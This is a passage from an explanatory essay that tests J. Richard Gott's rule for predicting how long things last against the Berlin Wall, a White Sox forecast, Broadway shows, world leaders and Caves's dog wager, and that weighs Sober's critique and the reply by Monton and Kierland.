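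The 50% interval is narrower, so it ought to be a harder test. Neither Sober nor Gott makes the following comparison, which sets Gott's rule against a constant yearly risk that leaves the Wall an average of 30 more years:

| Outcome after the 1969 visit | Gott's rule | Constant risk, 30-year mean | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls within 8 years | 50% | 23% | No |
| Falls after 2 2/3 to 24 years | 50% | 47% | Yes |
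| Falls after about 2 1/2 months to 312 years | 95% | 99% | Yes |
| Lasts more than 312 years | 2.5% | 0.003% | No |

The success of the 50% forecast is weak evidence for Gott's rule over the constant-risk model. Someone who initially found them equally plausible should now favour Gott's rule by only 50 to 47. The success of the wider interval slightly favours the constant-risk model, which made a fall in that range more likely. The failure of "gone within eight years", a forecast that Gott's rule also supports with 50% confidence, slightly favours constant risk as well. The models differ enormously on the chance of survival beyond 312 years, but we can't tell which is right about that from a wall that fell after 28 years.

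The Wall's fall does count against some other views. If the constant risk had been low enough to give the Wall an average of 200 more years, it would have had only a 10% chance of falling within Gott's 50% interval. Gott's forecast did better than a belief that the Wall was permanent, but many less extreme beliefs would have done about as well.

The choice of example weakens the evidence further. About half of all 50% forecasts should fail, and people have little reason to repeat the failures. If a dozen tourists in 1969 had each made such a forecast about a different thing, around six would later have had a success to talk about. Gott published partly because his forecast about the Wall had come true, so readers would have been less likely to hear about it if it had failed.

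Another of Gott's successful predictions, this one about baseball, fits a rival model better. In 1996 Glanz asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again. Gott gave a 95% chance that their next win would come more than two years later but before 5077, if the team still existed. They won in 2005, and Gott counts the prediction as correct. Caves calculates that Gott's rule had given them only a 10% chance of winning by then. Assuming instead that they were as likely to win each year as any other major-league team gives 26%.

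### Sober's demand for data

Sober wants to test the more specific predictions that follow from the random-sampling assumption. For an eight-year-old barrier, the assumption implies a one in forty chance of lasting between 152 and 312 more years, and the same chance of lasting longer than that. Sober thinks the Wall should be compared with other barriers that governments put up to separate people who share a culture, and he doubts that their lifetimes follow this pattern. He has similar doubts about repressive regimes. Gott's rule implies that one in forty of the regimes that reach 50 years will last over 1,950 years longer.

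These doubts are plausible, but Sober gives no data on barriers or regimes. His evidence about living things is firmer. Under Gott's rule, an older thing is likely to have more time left than a younger one. But the biologist Leigh Van Valen found evidence that the risk of extinction for a genus or family within a larger group doesn't depend on how long it has existed, and older individual animals generally have less time left than younger ones. Sober concludes that only observation can show which pattern applies to a particular kind of thing, and he expects most biologists would tell anyone who lacks data to collect some.

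Monton and Kierland reply with their example of an uninformed visitor to a geyser park, where one geyser has been going for seconds and another for millions of years. On their reading, Sober would make no prediction about either and would be no more surprised to see the ancient one stop than the new one. They find this agnosticism very hard to share, since a visitor who saw the ancient geyser stop would have arrived at just the right moment after millions of years.

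Monton and Kierland also suggest how Sober might defend himself. For all the visitor knows, most geysers last slightly longer than the ancient one has, and most of those in the park started at about the same time. In that case, it would not be unusual for the ancient one to stop. They accept that this is possible but think it less likely than the many possibilities in which the sight would be remarkable. They disagree with Sober about whether the prior needs evidence or whether someone without evidence may choose one by reasoning alone, but they don't call him irrational.

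Their reply gives a good reason to let age influence a forecast when data are hard to get or still being collected. It doesn't show that one in forty barriers that are eight years old will last more than three centuries longer. The reply also matters less for Berlin than for an unfamiliar geyser because, as Sober says, people already know something about how long walls and repressive regimes last.

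### Shows, leaders and dogs

Gott has tested the rule on much larger samples. On 27 May 1993 he found 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker*, phoned each theatre to ask when its show had opened, and calculated a 95% interval for how much longer it would run. By 2007, 40 had closed, each within its predicted interval.

In the latest published count, from 2016, 42 shows had closed within the predicted times and two were still running, according to an article quoted in *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion. One of the two was presumably *The Phantom of the Opera*, which later closed after 35 years, according to Stat Significant. It was about five years old in May 1993 and ran for almost 30 more, well within its 95% interval.

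The forecasts were correct for every show that had closed. One commenter in the discussion mistook 42 out of 44 for a success rate of 95%, and Decision Science News also calls the forecasts about 95% correct. Under the rule, about two of the 44 forecasts should fail, and if the results are independent, the chance that none would fail is about one in ten.

Like the Wall, the shows face a harder test at 50% confidence. Gott has published the figures for six of them:

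| Show | Days open by 27 May 1993 | Further days | Future duration ÷ past duration | Inside the 50% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* | 7 | 10 | 1.4 | Yes |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 | 765 | 32 | No |
| *Oleanna* | 226 | 234 | 1.0 | Yes |
| *The Will Rogers Follies* | 757 | 101 | 0.13 | No |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 | 2,803 | 3.6 | No |
| *Cats* | 3,885 | 2,663 | 0.7 | Yes |

Three of the six shows fall inside the range, and the rule predicts half. But six is a small sample, and Gott chose these shows as examples.

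The world leaders are a better sample because there are enough of them to include a useful number of failed predictions. Gott recorded the 313 heads of state and government in power on the same day in May 1993. By his count, the 95% interval was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. That is a success rate of 94.55%, assuming nobody still in office would serve past the age of 100.

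This is very close to 95%, which confirms that the date fell at an ordinary point in most of these leaders' careers. It doesn't show that the rule gives the right probabilities for a leader whose time in office you already know.

An imaginary group of dogs shows the difference. They all live for exactly 12 years, and their ages are spread evenly. Half of them are under six and will live to at least double their present age, which matches Gott's rule. But the rule's 50% chance is wrong for any dog whose age you know, because a dog under six is certain to double its age and a dog over six cannot. This is why Caves objects to applying the rule to a wall that Gott knew was eight years old.

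Caves's wager on the six dogs older than ten was about this. Gott answered that the rule applied to all 24 dogs on the list, and he later worked out how well it would do. Four months after Caves recorded their ages, every dog had outlived the lower limit of its 95% interval. Only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, could outlive their upper limits unless another dog broke the longevity record of 29.4 years. Gott therefore expected the formula to be right for at least 22 of the 24.

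He was probably right about that, but the test is easy to pass, because the 95% interval for a five-year-old dog runs from about seven weeks to 195 years. Caves's bet was about the chance that particular old dogs would double their ages, and that chance need not be one half even if the prediction succeeds across the whole list.

Gott cites better evidence for using age, a study of 2,256 leaders by the political scientists Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle. They found that a leader's time in power so far predicted how much longer the leader would stay better than any other factor they examined. This supports the idea behind Gott's rule in a way that a success rate for all leaders together can't, because it relates time served to time remaining. The study covers politicians, though, and a comparable test of the Berlin forecast would need a record of how much longer other eight-year-old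 barriers lasted.
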